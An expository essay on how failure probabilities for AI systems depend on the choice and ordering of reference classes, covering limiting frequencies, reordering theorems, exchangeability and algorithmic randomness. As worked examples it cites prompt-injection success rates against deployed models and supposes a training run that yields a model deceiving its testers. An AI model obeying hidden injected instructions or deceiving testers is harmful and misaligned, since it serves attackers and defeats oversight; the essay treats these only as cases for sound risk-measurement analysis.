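# Probabilities for AI outcomes over infinite or arbitrarily ordered reference classes

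## What is a reference class, and can one of AI systems be infinite?

A reference class is a population in which someone counts the members that have a certain attribute and treats their share as a probability. To price life insurance for a man of fifty, for example, an insurer finds the share of fifty-year-old men who die within a year. People who estimate risks from artificial intelligence often reason the same way, using the share of training runs that yield a dangerous model or the share of possible goals that are harmful. Sometimes the population they have in mind is infinite, which creates two problems that insurers don't face. The share can depend on the order in which one counts the members, and the standard rules of probability do not allow every member to have equal weight.

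To answer "What is the probability that a deployed model fails badly?" with a proportion, we have to specify a population (which deployments?), an attribute (does a wrong answer count, or only something like a deleted database?), and a way of counting, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer serves a model to 1,000 companies, which run ten million sessions in a month. Sixty sessions end in a bad failure, spread over 50 companies. Then 5% of the companies had a bad failure, and 0.0006% of the sessions did. Both figures are correct, so the "failure rate" in a safety report depends on a choice between counting companies and counting sessions, which the question left open.

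### Some vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three concepts of probability: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is, and a physical feature of systems in the world.

A chance is a physical probability. A radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it. A credence is a person's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so a forecaster who is 30% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.3. A relative frequency is the proportion of trials that had a given outcome. If a coin landed heads in nine of ten tosses, its relative frequency of heads is 0.9, though the coin may well be fair. All three can differ for the same event. A training run that starts from random numbers might have a chance of 0.02 of producing a model that deceives its testers.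 The engineer in charge might have a credence of 0.1 in that outcome, and its relative frequency might be 0 because it happened in none of the five runs so far.

The usual mathematical rules of probability are axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. One of them is finite additivity, which says that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive outcomes add up to the probability that one of them occurs. For example, a fair die lands on an even number with probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Countable additivity extends the rule to an endless list of exclusive outcomes. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the first heads may come on toss one, two, three and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Kolmogorov regarded infinite cases as idealised models of real random processes, and he admitted that his restriction to countably additive models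 was arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still controversial whether everyone should accept countable additivity.

The axioms do not determine which probabilities to start with. One old way to choose them is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favour any of them. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing favours any door, each gets probability 1/3. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, although he criticized it.

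A collection is countably infinite if it is infinite and one can list its members as first, second, third and so on, with each member at a definite place in the list. The whole numbers are one example. All possible computer programs are another, because every program is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one can list the strings of one character, then those of two, and so on. The points on a line are not countably infinite, because no such list can include them all.

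### Actual cases and imagined ones

Some philosophers have said that a probability is a share, rather than something a share helps to estimate. The simplest version of this view is finite frequentism. Alan Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, defines it as the view that the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class is the relative frequency of its actual occurrences there. He gives fifteen arguments against it.

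Defining probability as the actual frequency in a finite reference class has the advantage that anyone with the records can calculate it. But the definition gives strange results when there are few records. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of 0 or 1, however it is weighted. Any coin tossed an odd number of times counts as biased. Similar problems arise for AI systems. A model has no failure probability before it is released, which is when people most want to know it. And a class of 200 test attempts can yield only multiples of 0.5%, so the frequency of failure in it cannot equal a true chance of one in a thousand.

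The opposite problem is that some shares are not what anyone would call probabilities. The encyclopedia's author puts himself into a class with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that he has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet tall. We can calculate a share for any collection of objects, but it is interesting as a probability only if the objects were grouped in an appropriate way. This matters for lists of "possible AI systems" because somebody has to choose what goes on them.

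Partly because of such problems, John Venn, Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises turned to infinite classes. In the form of their position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hypothetical frequentism, probability is a limiting relative frequency, the value that the share of members with the attribute approaches as one counts further along an endless list. If no such list exists, one imagines it. On this view, saying that a model fails with probability 0.001 means that if people kept using it forever under the same conditions, the running share of failures would settle at 0.001. Small numbers of members are no longer a problem, and the probability can take any value from 0 to 1.

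The endless series is imaginary, though. A coin would have to survive infinitely many tosses without wearing out, and a model that its developer retires after a year would have to keep running forever, with new users always arriving. It isn't obvious that there is any fact about what would happen under those conditions. Observations don't help either, because no finite record logically constrains the limit. If a model behaved perfectly for its first billion sessions and failed in every later one, its limiting failure rate would be 1. The imagined series also has to come in some order, and rearranging the same results can change the limit.

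Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, offers a more modest defence of hypothetical frequencies, based on John Norton's distinction between idealisations and approximations. An idealisation is a separate model that is analogous to its target, while an approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. Steeger grants that Hájek's arguments count against hypothetical frequencies as idealisations, but denies that they count against them as approximations. This seems to fit how engineers talk. An engineer who says that a model fails once in a thousand sessions "in the long run" is roughly describing a large but finite number of sessions, though she still has to specify which sessions she means.

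### One deployment, several failure rates

The ordinary reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many classes, which can give it different probabilities. A male, non-smoking philosophy professor has a different probability of living to eighty depending on whether we count men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. A deployed AI system also belongs to many classes, so the probability we assign to an outcome depends on which class we use.

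Suppose a company lets Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, operate office computers through their graphical interface. The company worries about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker. VentureBeat reported the developer's own test results. In a constrained coding environment the attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, with the model's extended thinking switched on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the attacker had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. (These are rates under deliberate attack, and say nothing of how often an ordinary session goes wrong.)

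The failure rate for this company's deployment depends on which reference class it is placed in. For "deployments of this model", the rate is an average that depends on what other customers do. If nine in ten attacks hit coding sessions and the rest hit graphical ones without safeguards, the average for a single attempt is about 1.8%; with an even split it is 8.9%. The class "deployments with tool access" also includes other developers' models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar divide for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates when the attack comes through the chat and higher ones when it comes through tools and outside content. For "all deployments", nobody can work out the rate from what developers publish. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 against injection in four kinds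 of setting, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 in one, and Google had published no such test for Gemini 3.x.

The model version also matters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. A class such as "Anthropic's models with tool access" therefore mixes quite different systems.

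It is sensible to use the narrowest class with enough data, but even narrow classes mix cases with different chances of success. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have had about a 98% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. The test found a success rate of 78.6% after 200. Presumably some of the attack scenarios were easy and others nearly hopeless, and 17.8% is an average over both. One could split the class again by scenario, and then by wording, until its only member is one company's assistant on one afternoon, but the share of successes would then be either 0 or 1, which is useless for planning.

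Treating the probability as a credence doesn't help much either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's credences, and credits Hájek with showing, in 2007, that the problem reaches well beyond frequentism. The company's security officer may form any credence she likes, but if she wants the test results to guide it, she has to decide which of them apply to her case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that when someone makes many predictions at once, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A developer with thousands of customers can compare its forecasts with what happened in many overlapping groups and correct them, but a single customer has only its own case to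 go on.

All of this happens with finite classes. With an infinite class, people who agree on the population must also agree on the order in which to count it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the reference sequence problem.

### Where infinity comes in

Most of what people count when they study AI systems is finite. Developers have carried out a finite number of training runs. The seed of a run, the number that starts its random-number generator, is typically a string of 32 or 64 bits, and 64 bits allow about 18 billion billion seeds. A neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, also have a finite number of possible settings. For a network that keeps 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, that number is 2^(1.6 trillion), which has about 480 billion digits. Theorists often treat weights as real numbers because it makes calculation easier. That would make the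 possible settings infinite, and too many even to list, but chips store each weight with a finite number of digits.

Infinity enters in four ways:

- Imagined endless repetition. Someone explains the chance of a bad training run as the share of bad runs "if we trained this model over and over for ever". The runs are fictional.
- An unbounded future. The question whether an AI system will *ever* cause a catastrophe sets no last year. By any given date the number of deployments is finite, but if history has no end, the total may have none either.
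- The set of all possible programs or goals. "Build exactly one bridge", "build exactly two bridges" and so on is already an endless list of goals. A network of fixed size can distinguish only finitely many of them, so the infinity appears when an argument drops the limit on size.
- An infinite universe. If space goes on for ever and is much the same everywhere, then endlessly many civilisations may build AI, and the share of them that survive it is a share of an infinite class.

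A class of actual AI systems can be infinite only if time or space is infinite. The other infinite classes consist of things people have imagined or defined.

For many purposes, only finite populations matter, and the order of counting makes no difference. A team that wants to know how many of last March's sessions failed can go through the logs forwards or backwards and will get the same total. But this is true only if somebody finishes the count. Nobody finishes counting a huge population, so the order can affect the result even when the population is finite.

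Suppose a model will handle a billion sessions in its lifetime, of which ten million, or 1%, will fail. The first hundred million are plain chat, and 10,000 of those fail. A team that counts sessions by date and stops there finds a failure rate of 0.01%. A hundred million later sessions, in which the model uses tools, contain nine million of the failures, so a team that counts only those finds a rate of 9%. Both calculations are correct, but one estimate is 900 times the other because the teams took the same finite population in different orders and each counted only a tenth of it. A large network has so many possible weight settings that any count will cover only a vanishing fraction of them.

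Random sampling would give a good estimate for the billion sessions. A random draw of 10,000 from the entire billion would contain about 100 failures, usually between 80 and 120, however the sessions were arranged. But nobody can draw from sessions that have not happened yet, so in practice the sample comes from the early part of the list. Both teams missed the true share of failures, 1%, but an endless list with no natural order may not have a true share at all.

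## Why does the counting order change the frequency?

On the hypothetical frequentist's view a probability is a limit, so it helps to write the limit down. Number the deployments of a model 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and let F(n) be the number of failures among the first n. The running share of failures is then F(n)/n, and the limiting relative frequency is the number L that this share approaches, if there is one:

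L = lim F(n)/n as n → ∞

"The running share approaches L" means that for any margin around L, however narrow, the share stays within that margin after some point in the list.

Mathematicians apply the same formula to sets of whole numbers and call the result natural density, or asymptotic density. Nathanson and Parikh, in *Density of sets of natural numbers and the Lévy group*, define it by counting the members of a set that are no greater than n, dividing by n, and letting n grow. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of 100 have density 1/100. The perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) have density 0, because there are only about √n of them up to n, and √n/n approaches 0. A limiting failure rate is the density of the positions of the failures in the list.

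The squares also show that density measures how closely a set's members are spaced along the list, not how many members the set has. There are as many squares as whole numbers, in the sense that we can pair each whole number with its square (1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9) and have none left over on either side. Reordering the list can change a set's density without adding or removing any numbers.

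### The same deployments at 1% and at 50%

Suppose deployments are numbered by date and every hundredth one fails. The failures are deployments 100, 200, 300 and so on, so the limiting failure rate is 1%.

The same deployments can also be listed by alternating failures and successes, keeping each group in its original order. The new list begins 100, 1, 200, 2, 300, 3, and it still contains every deployment exactly once. Deployment 7,000, for example, is the 70th failure, so it is in position 139. Deployment 250 is the 248th success, so it is in position 496. But every second entry is now a failure, so the limiting failure rate is 50%.

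The first 1,000 places of the new list hold 500 failures and 500 successes. The successes all come from the first 505 deployments, while the failures come from as far ahead as deployment 50,000. Continuing the alternation requires taking failures from further and further ahead, but the endless original list never runs out of them. The number of skipped successes keeps growing, but each one eventually gets a place.

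Reordering can also lower a share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reorders the whole numbers so that only every fourth number is even: 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4, 13, 15, 17, 6 and so on. The limiting share of even numbers falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

### How to reach any rate

These are instances of a general theorem. A list with infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes can be reordered to give any limiting failure rate from 0 to 1. Brech, Brendle and Telles (2024) state this result for sets of whole numbers in *Density cardinals* and call it a simple observation. They add that the numbers can also be reordered so that the set has no density, because its running share of the numbers counted never settles on a limit.

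For a target strictly between 0 and 1, there is an easy recipe. Keep the failures in one queue and the successes in another, each by date. Start with a failure. After that, whenever the running share of failures is above the target, list the next success, and otherwise list the next failure. With a target of 30%, the deployments from the example come out like this:

| Place in new list | Deployment | Result | Share of failures so far |
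|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | failure | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | success | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | success | 33.3% |
| 4 | 3 | success | 25% |
| 5 | 200 | failure | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | success | 33.3% |
| 7 | 5 | success | 28.6% |
| 8 | 300 | failure | 37.5% |
| 9 | 6 | success | 33.3% |
| 10 | 7 | success | 30% |

After ten places the share is exactly on target, and the pattern starts again.

For this to count as a reordering, every deployment must appear in the new list. If the recipe kept adding only successes, the share of failures would fall towards 0 and eventually stop exceeding the target, so the next entry would have to be a failure. Likewise, if it kept adding only failures, their share would rise towards 1 and eventually exceed the target, so the next entry would have to be a success. The recipe therefore draws from both queues infinitely often. Since it always takes the deployment at the front, it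 reaches each one after finitely many steps.

The running share must also approach the target, r. An exact match after n entries would require rn failures, so let D = F(n) − rn be the surplus. Each new failure raises D by 1 − r, and each new success lowers it by r. The recipe adds a failure only when D is zero or negative, so D never rises above 1 − r. It adds a success only when D is positive, so D always stays above −r. D therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the running share, which differs from r by D/n, is off by less than 1/n. The error is below 0.1 percentage points after a thousand entries and below 0.0001 percentage points after a million. The argument doesn't use any special feature of r, so it also works for an irrational target such as 1/π.

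The recipe does not work for targets of 0 or 1. With a target of 0, the share of failures stays above the target after the first failure, so no other failure is ever placed. Spacing the failures ever more thinly solves this. If they are at places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, every failure has a place, but the first million places contain only 20 of them, and the limiting rate is 0. Spacing the successes this way instead gives a rate of 1.

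Brech and colleagues took the idea from an older theorem of Bernhard Riemann's about infinite sums. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... comes to about 0.693. If we reorder the terms so that two negative terms follow each positive one, the sum is half as large. Riemann showed that reordering the terms of such a series can produce any total. We add positive terms until the total passes the target, then negative terms until it drops below, and repeat. This works because the positive terms alone would add up to infinity, as would the negative ones, while the individual terms shrink to nothing. The two queues of deployments also never run out, and each new entry moves the running share less and less as the list gets longer.

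### Rates and orders that are safe

Suppose an endless list contains exactly twelve failures. After n entries, the share of failures is at most 12/n, which goes to 0 in any order. If the list instead contains exactly twelve successes, the share of failures goes to 1 in any order. Order can change the limit only if the list contains infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes. In that case, by the theorem, reordering the list can produce any limit from 0 to 1.

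So reordering can change any limiting failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, such as 1%, because such a rate requires infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes. It can also change some rates of 0. If a model fails at deployments 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its limiting failure rate by date is 0, but it fails infinitely often, so a list that alternates failures and successes would give a rate of 50%. A rate that no reordering can change contains little information. For example, the rate is 0 both for a model that fails twelve times in an endless future and for one that fails twelve million times.

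Brech and colleagues prove that checking a rate in other orders cannot show that it is immune to reordering, even if the list of orders is infinite. For any such list, they construct a set that has density 0 in the original order and in every order on the list. They choose its members one at a time, each far along in the original order and in all the listed orders considered up to that point. Because the set and its complement are both infinite, some order missing from the list would give the set a density of 1/2.

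Many reorderings are harmless, however. If we swap each deployment with its neighbour, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, no limiting rate changes. Sleziak and Ziman (2013), in *Lévy group and density measures*, give the exact condition. A reordering changes no limiting rate if the fraction of the first n members that it moves beyond place n goes to 0 as n grows. If that fraction doesn't go to 0, the running share of some set changes by an amount that doesn't go to 0 either. The harmless reorderings form the Lévy group, which Paul Lévy introduced in 1951.

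The alternating list fails this test. The first 1,000 deployments by date include 990 successes, but only 500 of those are in the first 1,000 places of the new list. The other 490 are further down, replaced by 490 failures from later dates. These replacements fill 49% of the first 1,000 places, which raises the failure rate there from 1% to 50%.

If a reordering changes the rate of one attribute, then some other attribute that had a rate by date has none in the new order. This follows from a theorem of Nathanson and Parikh: if every set that had a density still has one after a reordering, then all those densities are unchanged. So rates by date can't all be converted into rates in the new order, as they could be if the reordering were like a change of units.

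For example, suppose the developer audits one deployment in a hundred, switching back and forth between two policies. Under the first, it audits every failure. Under the second, it audits the deployments whose numbers end in 01, which are all successes. Each period covers a thousand times as many deployments as all earlier periods combined. When deployments are counted by date, the limiting share audited is 1%. In the alternating list, failures make up half the entries and successes ending in 01 only about 0.5%, so the audited share keeps swinging between roughly 50% and 0.5% and never settles to a limit.

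Which reorderings are harmless also depends on how one measures the share. In *On Lévy type subgroups of the symmetric group of ω*, Alam and Das (2026) divide the count by a growing function of n other than n itself. Different functions can lead to different groups of reorderings, and Alam and Das find as many of these groups as there are points on a line, none of which contains another.

### Two natural orders

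A frequentist might accept all of this but object that ordering deployments by date is natural, while alternating failures and successes is a contrived order that nobody would actually use.

In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* (2009), Alan Hájek objects, among other things, that the limit depends on the order. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that the order in time may be natural, but points out that there can be more than one natural order. He imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shunts backwards and forwards along a west-east track. The tosses have an order in time and an order in space, and the two may differ greatly.

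Suppose the track runs east without end from a western terminus, with a post at every kilometre, and the passenger tosses the coin once at each post. The train moves forward and back, so the tosses happen at posts 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on. The coin lands heads at every odd-numbered post and tails at every even-numbered one. In time order, the results repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3. A surveyor who walks east from the terminus and writes down the result at each post finds heads and tails alternating, so her limiting frequency of heads is 1/2.

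The passenger and the surveyor both count correctly and include every toss. After 300 tosses there have been 200 heads and 100 tails. The first 200 posts are complete, with 100 of each. The other 100 heads lie further east, at every second post, and the coin will land tails at the posts between them when the train returns. The unfinished stretch of track always has surplus heads. The passenger counts them as they happen, but the surveyor reaches them only after the coin has landed tails at the posts between them.

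This is the reference sequence problem at work. The passenger and the surveyor agree completely about the class, which is the tosses of this coin on this train, and differ only in the sequence. Narrowing the class doesn't help, because any part of it that still has infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails can be reordered in the same way. (Frequentists can object that the train's movements match the results suspiciously well, but to exclude such cases they need an account of what makes a sequence random.)

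Something similar could happen with deployments. Suppose that a developer starts 100 each day and that one of them fails and shuts down the same day. The other 99 succeed, and those that start on day n end on day 2n, so a success that starts on day 50 ends on day 100. The developer could reasonably list its deployments by start date or by end date. If it lists them by start date, the limiting failure rate is 1%. If it lists them by end date, the rate is about 2%, because by any given day all the failures so far have ended but only about half of the successes have.

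This case depends on deployments lasting longer and longer without limit. If none runs for more than ten years, only those started in the last ten years can be unfinished at any time, and their share of the total approaches zero as the total grows. By Sleziak and Ziman's condition, the two orders then give the same rate. I don't expect real records to disagree in this way very often, but the definition of a limiting frequency allows it.

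### Why finite populations escape

A complete count of a finite population gives the same share in any order. If every hundredth deployment out of 10,000 fails, there are 100 failures. Alternating failures with successes keeps the running share of failures around 50% for the first 200 places. The remaining 9,800 entries are all successes, so the share drops to 10% by place 1,000 and to 1% by place 10,000. Reordering a finite list changes the running share before the end, but not the final share. Because an endless list has no last entry, its frequency is the limit of the running share, and reordering can change that limit.

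Steeger, who defends limits as inexact descriptions of finite populations, regards the dependence on order as a defect of infinite populations and a reason to avoid drawing conclusions from them. He notes that the same problem arises in biology. Geneticists sometimes treat a population as infinitely large so that chance fluctuations disappear and they can predict exactly what proportion of the next generation will carry a gene. But in an infinite population, that proportion depends on the order in which one lists the organisms. The geneticists only need the proportion in a large finite population to be close to the predicted value.

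He also gives an example from geometry. If you stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. If you stretch a cylinder of radius 1 instead, the ratio approaches 2. Both shapes approach the same infinitely long cylinder, which therefore has no definite ratio. But 2.36 is still a very good approximation of the ratio for long ellipsoids.

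In the same way, both failure rates in the example of the ever-longer deployments accurately describe large finite populations. The 1% rate describes all the deployments that had started by some date, and the 2% rate describes all those that had ended by then.

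## Does randomness make the order irrelevant?

Whoever built the alternating list had to know that deployments 100, 200 and 300 were failures before moving them to the front. If each deployment fails by chance, nobody knows in advance which ones will fail, and an order chosen without knowing the outcomes almost certainly has no effect on the failure rate.

### The law of large numbers under reordering

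Suppose each deployment of a model fails independently with the same probability p. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of failures among the first n deployments, F(n)/n, then approaches p with probability 1 as n grows. A model with a 1% chance of failure could still fail every time, but the sequences in which the share doesn't approach p have a combined probability of 0.

Suppose each deployment fails independently with probability p, and we list the deployments in the alternating order 100, 1, 200, 2, 300, 3 and so on. The first three entries turn out failure, success, failure with probability p × (1 − p) × p, the same as for deployments 1, 2 and 3. The first n entries are always n different deployments, so any particular pattern with k failures has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) in either order. The probabilities of these finite patterns determine all the probabilities for the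 endless series. The new list therefore has the same probability distribution as the original, and its limiting failure rate is p with probability one. This order raised the failure rate from 1% to 50% when every hundredth deployment failed, but the rate almost surely stays at 1% when each deployment has an independent 1% chance of failing.

The passenger and the surveyor on the endless railway would also agree if the tosses were fair and independent and the train's route didn't depend on how they landed. With probability 1, both would find a limiting frequency of 1/2. They disagreed earlier because the coin landed heads at every odd-numbered post, and the probability of a fair coin doing that forever is 0.

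An order can even depend on outcomes, as long as it depends only on those already listed. Suppose that after each failure an auditor jumps a thousand deployments ahead, and after each success she goes back to the earliest one she skipped. The next deployment she opens still has a chance p of being a failure, because she chose it before seeing its outcome.

The order can matter when a deployment's outcome affects its place in the list, even if nobody intended that effect. In the example of the ever-longer deployments, successes took longer to end than failures. If each of those deployments independently has a 1% chance of failing, the failure rate is still 1% when they are ordered by start date but about 2% when they are ordered by end date, with probability one in each case. Only the start date is independent of the outcome, although both orderings look equally neutral.

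The chances also have to be equal. If deployments alternate between chat, with a 1% chance of failure, and tool use, with a 5% chance, the limiting rate by date is 3%. A list with three chat deployments for every tool deployment has a limiting rate of 2%, and one can write it without looking at any outcomes. Because the outcomes are random, reordering this way within one kind of deployment doesn't change that kind's rate, but randomness doesn't determine the proportions in which to mix the kinds.

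### Before and after the outcomes

This may seem to contradict the reordering theorem. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, almost every series contains infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes, so some order gives it a rate of 50% and another gives it a rate of 90%.

The two results are compatible because they choose the order at different times. If we fix an order before the outcomes occur, the rate is p with probability one, but if we choose the order after seeing the outcomes, we can get any rate we like. Similarly, when we pick a random point between 0 and 1, any number we name beforehand has probability 0 of being picked, but afterward we can always name the number that came up.

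For each order, the series whose rate in that order is not p form an exceptional set with probability 0. By countable additivity, the union of countably many such sets also has probability 0. So if someone fixes a countable list of orders before the outcomes occur, then with probability 1 every order on the list gives the rate p. This covers every order that a computer program can generate, because there are only countably many programs. But there are uncountably many orders in total, and the union of all their exceptional sets includes almost every series.

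We can also keep the series fixed and vary its order. A proof by Brech and colleagues shows that, for any series with infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes, the running share of failures keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1 in all orders except those in a "meager" set, which is small in a topological sense. This is because, however an order starts, we can continue it with failures until their share exceeds 99%, then with successes until it drops below 1%, and so on.

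So for any given order, nearly all series have the rate p, and for any given series, nearly all orders give no rate. Only the first "nearly all" is a statement about probability, because the chance process assigns probabilities to the series, but nothing assigns them to the orders.

### When nobody knows the chance

In practice p is usually unknown. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who thought all probabilities are credences, showed in the 1930s that the argument about order doesn't require knowing p, or even believing in physical chances.

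His condition is that the trials are exchangeable, which means that their joint probabilities stay the same when finitely many of them trade places. For example, someone who finds "deployment 3 fails and deployment 8 succeeds" exactly as likely as "deployment 8 fails and deployment 3 succeeds", and likewise for all other such swaps, treats the deployments as exchangeable. De Finetti proved that if an endless series of yes-or-no trials is exchangeable, then the probability that a particular k of n trials fail and the others succeed is

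∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ)

where θ ranges from 0 to 1 and μ is a probability distribution over its values. In other words, this person's credences are exactly those of someone who believes that the trials are independent with a common chance θ, and who isn't sure what θ is.

Suppose an engineer thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Her credence that the first deployment fails is 3%. If it does fail, her credence in the higher rate rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and her credence that the second deployment fails rises to about 4.3%. The deployments are exchangeable for her but not independent, since each one is evidence about the others. Before she observes any deployments, she has credence 1/2 that the limiting failure rate is 1% and credence 1/2 that it is 5%, so she is certain that it won't be 3%.

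She can also be certain that any order fixed in advance will have the same limit as the order by date, though she doesn't know what that limit is. The definition of exchangeability covers only finitely many swaps, whereas reordering an endless list can move every trial. But the first thousand entries of the new list all come from a finite stretch of the old one, so finitely many swaps can bring them to the front. They therefore have the same joint probabilities as the first thousand trials by date. This holds for any finite number of entries, so the two lists have the same joint probabilities. Given θ, the strong law then implies that both lists have the limit θ.

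The theorem needs an endless series. If we draw both balls from a bag that holds one black and one white, the draws are exchangeable, but they can't behave like independent draws with an unknown chance, because independent draws would sometimes have the same colour. More importantly, exchangeability is an assumption about the trials, and we need evidence to tell whether real training runs and deployments satisfy it.

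### Von Mises's collectives

De Finetti and the strong law both start from probabilities. Richard von Mises wanted to define probability by frequencies alone, so he had to describe randomness as a property of the endless series itself. He said that probabilities exist only in a "collective", a series in which the share of each attribute converges to a limit and that limit stays the same in every subsequence selected by an admissible rule. Under such a rule, whether a trial is included may depend on the outcomes of earlier trials but not on its own outcome.

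As Steeger explains, the second condition rules out series that a gambler could exploit. A coin that alternates heads and tails forever has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but the rule "take the odd-numbered tosses" selects only heads if the first toss is heads. Von Mises couldn't allow every rule, because "take the tosses that land heads" would give a frequency of 1 in any series with infinitely many heads, leaving only trivial collectives.

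In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed admitting all and only the rules that a computer could carry out. There are countably many of these, and Abraham Wald had already proved that collectives exist for any countable set of rules, so the definition was consistent. But in 1939 Jean Ville had shown that for any countable set of rules, there is a collective with a limiting frequency of 1/2 in which, from some point on, the share of heads approaches 1/2 only from above. A gambler who bet a dollar on heads every time would never be behind from that point on. With a real fair coin, the lead switches between heads and tails forever with probability one. Church's definition therefore admits series that a fair coin has probability zero of producing.

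An admissible rule leaves out some trials but keeps the rest in their original order. It never moves a toss from place 50,000 to place 3, for example, so von Mises's second condition doesn't directly guarantee anything about reordering.

### Random series and computable reorderings

Per Martin-Löf gave a stronger definition of randomness in 1966, using probability theory from the start. A Martin-Löf test is a sequence of sets of series, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. A computer program can describe these sets step by step, and their probabilities are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A series fails the test if it belongs to all of the sets. For a fair coin, U₁ could contain the series that start with heads, U₂ those that start with two heads, and U₃ those that start with three. Only the series in which the coin always lands heads fails this test. A series is Martin-Löf random if it passes every Martin-Löf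 test, and a fair coin produces such a series with probability one.

A Martin-Löf random series stays random under any reordering that a computer can carry out. *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (Nies and Stephan, 2017) gives a short proof. If the reordered series failed some Martin-Löf test, we could test the original series by reordering it and applying that test to the result. This combined procedure is also a Martin-Löf test, because a computer can carry out the reordering and because reordering doesn't change the probabilities. The original series would fail it, so the original series wouldn't have been random.

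Since Martin-Löf random series obey the law of large numbers, the share of heads in each of them is 1/2 in every computable order. In *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, Astor (2014) calls this property an intrinsic density of 1/2. This result identifies particular series with a stable rate, whereas the strong law guarantees only that a fair coin will almost certainly produce one.

Predictable series are at the opposite extreme. Suppose a program can work out which deployments fail, and there are infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes. Astor shows that for any failure rate a computer can calculate, some computable reordering gives the list that rate, and that another reordering leaves it with no rate. This applies to a series in which every hundredth deployment fails. It also applies to an endless simulation driven by a pseudorandom number generator, if it has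 infinitely many of both outcomes. The results may look perfectly random, but the generator is a deterministic program, so the reordering program can run it first to find out where the failures will be.

*Permutations of the integers induce only the trivial automorphism of the Turing degrees*, a 2016 paper, extends the result from fair coins to trials with any chance p, and from computable orders to any order, as long as the series is random relative to that order. That is, the series must pass every test even if the testing program can read the order. This condition gives "chosen without looking at the outcomes" a precise meaning for a single series. An order that alternates heads and tails fails the condition, because a program could find the positions of all the heads by reading every second entry of the order.

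Weaker definitions of randomness give mixed results. Nies and Stephan report that every computable reordering also preserves two of them, Schnorr randomness and computable randomness. Schnorr randomness uses only tests whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Computable randomness requires that no computable betting strategy wins unlimited money on the series.

If we only consider betting strategies that run in polynomial time, which is roughly what computer scientists mean by "fast", the result fails. Such a strategy gets more time for bets further down the list. Nies and Stephan construct a series on which no fast strategy succeeds, then move some early outcomes so far back that a fast strategy has time to compute them and profit. If the reordering and its reverse are both fast to compute, the answer depends on unsolved problems in complexity theory. (Losing randomness in this sense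 doesn't have to change the share of heads. It only means that somebody could make money.)

One could also let the gambler choose the order in which to bet on the outcomes, as Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness does. According to *When does randomness come from randomness?* (2015), this definition is at least as strong as computable randomness and no stronger than Martin-Löf randomness, and whether it is equivalent to Martin-Löf randomness was then a major open question.

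The least demanding option is to require only that the share is 1/2 in every computable order, which is all a frequentist needs. Astor proves that such a series also has a share of 1/2 in every computable sample without repeated trials. The proof turns the sample into a complete reordering by inserting the skipped trials at places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The fraction of the list in those places shrinks to zero, so the inserted trials don't affect the limit.

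### Can the frequentist use these results?

A frequentist might hope that these theorems answer the objection about order. Random series have the same limit in every reasonable order, so defining probability as that limit would seem harmless.

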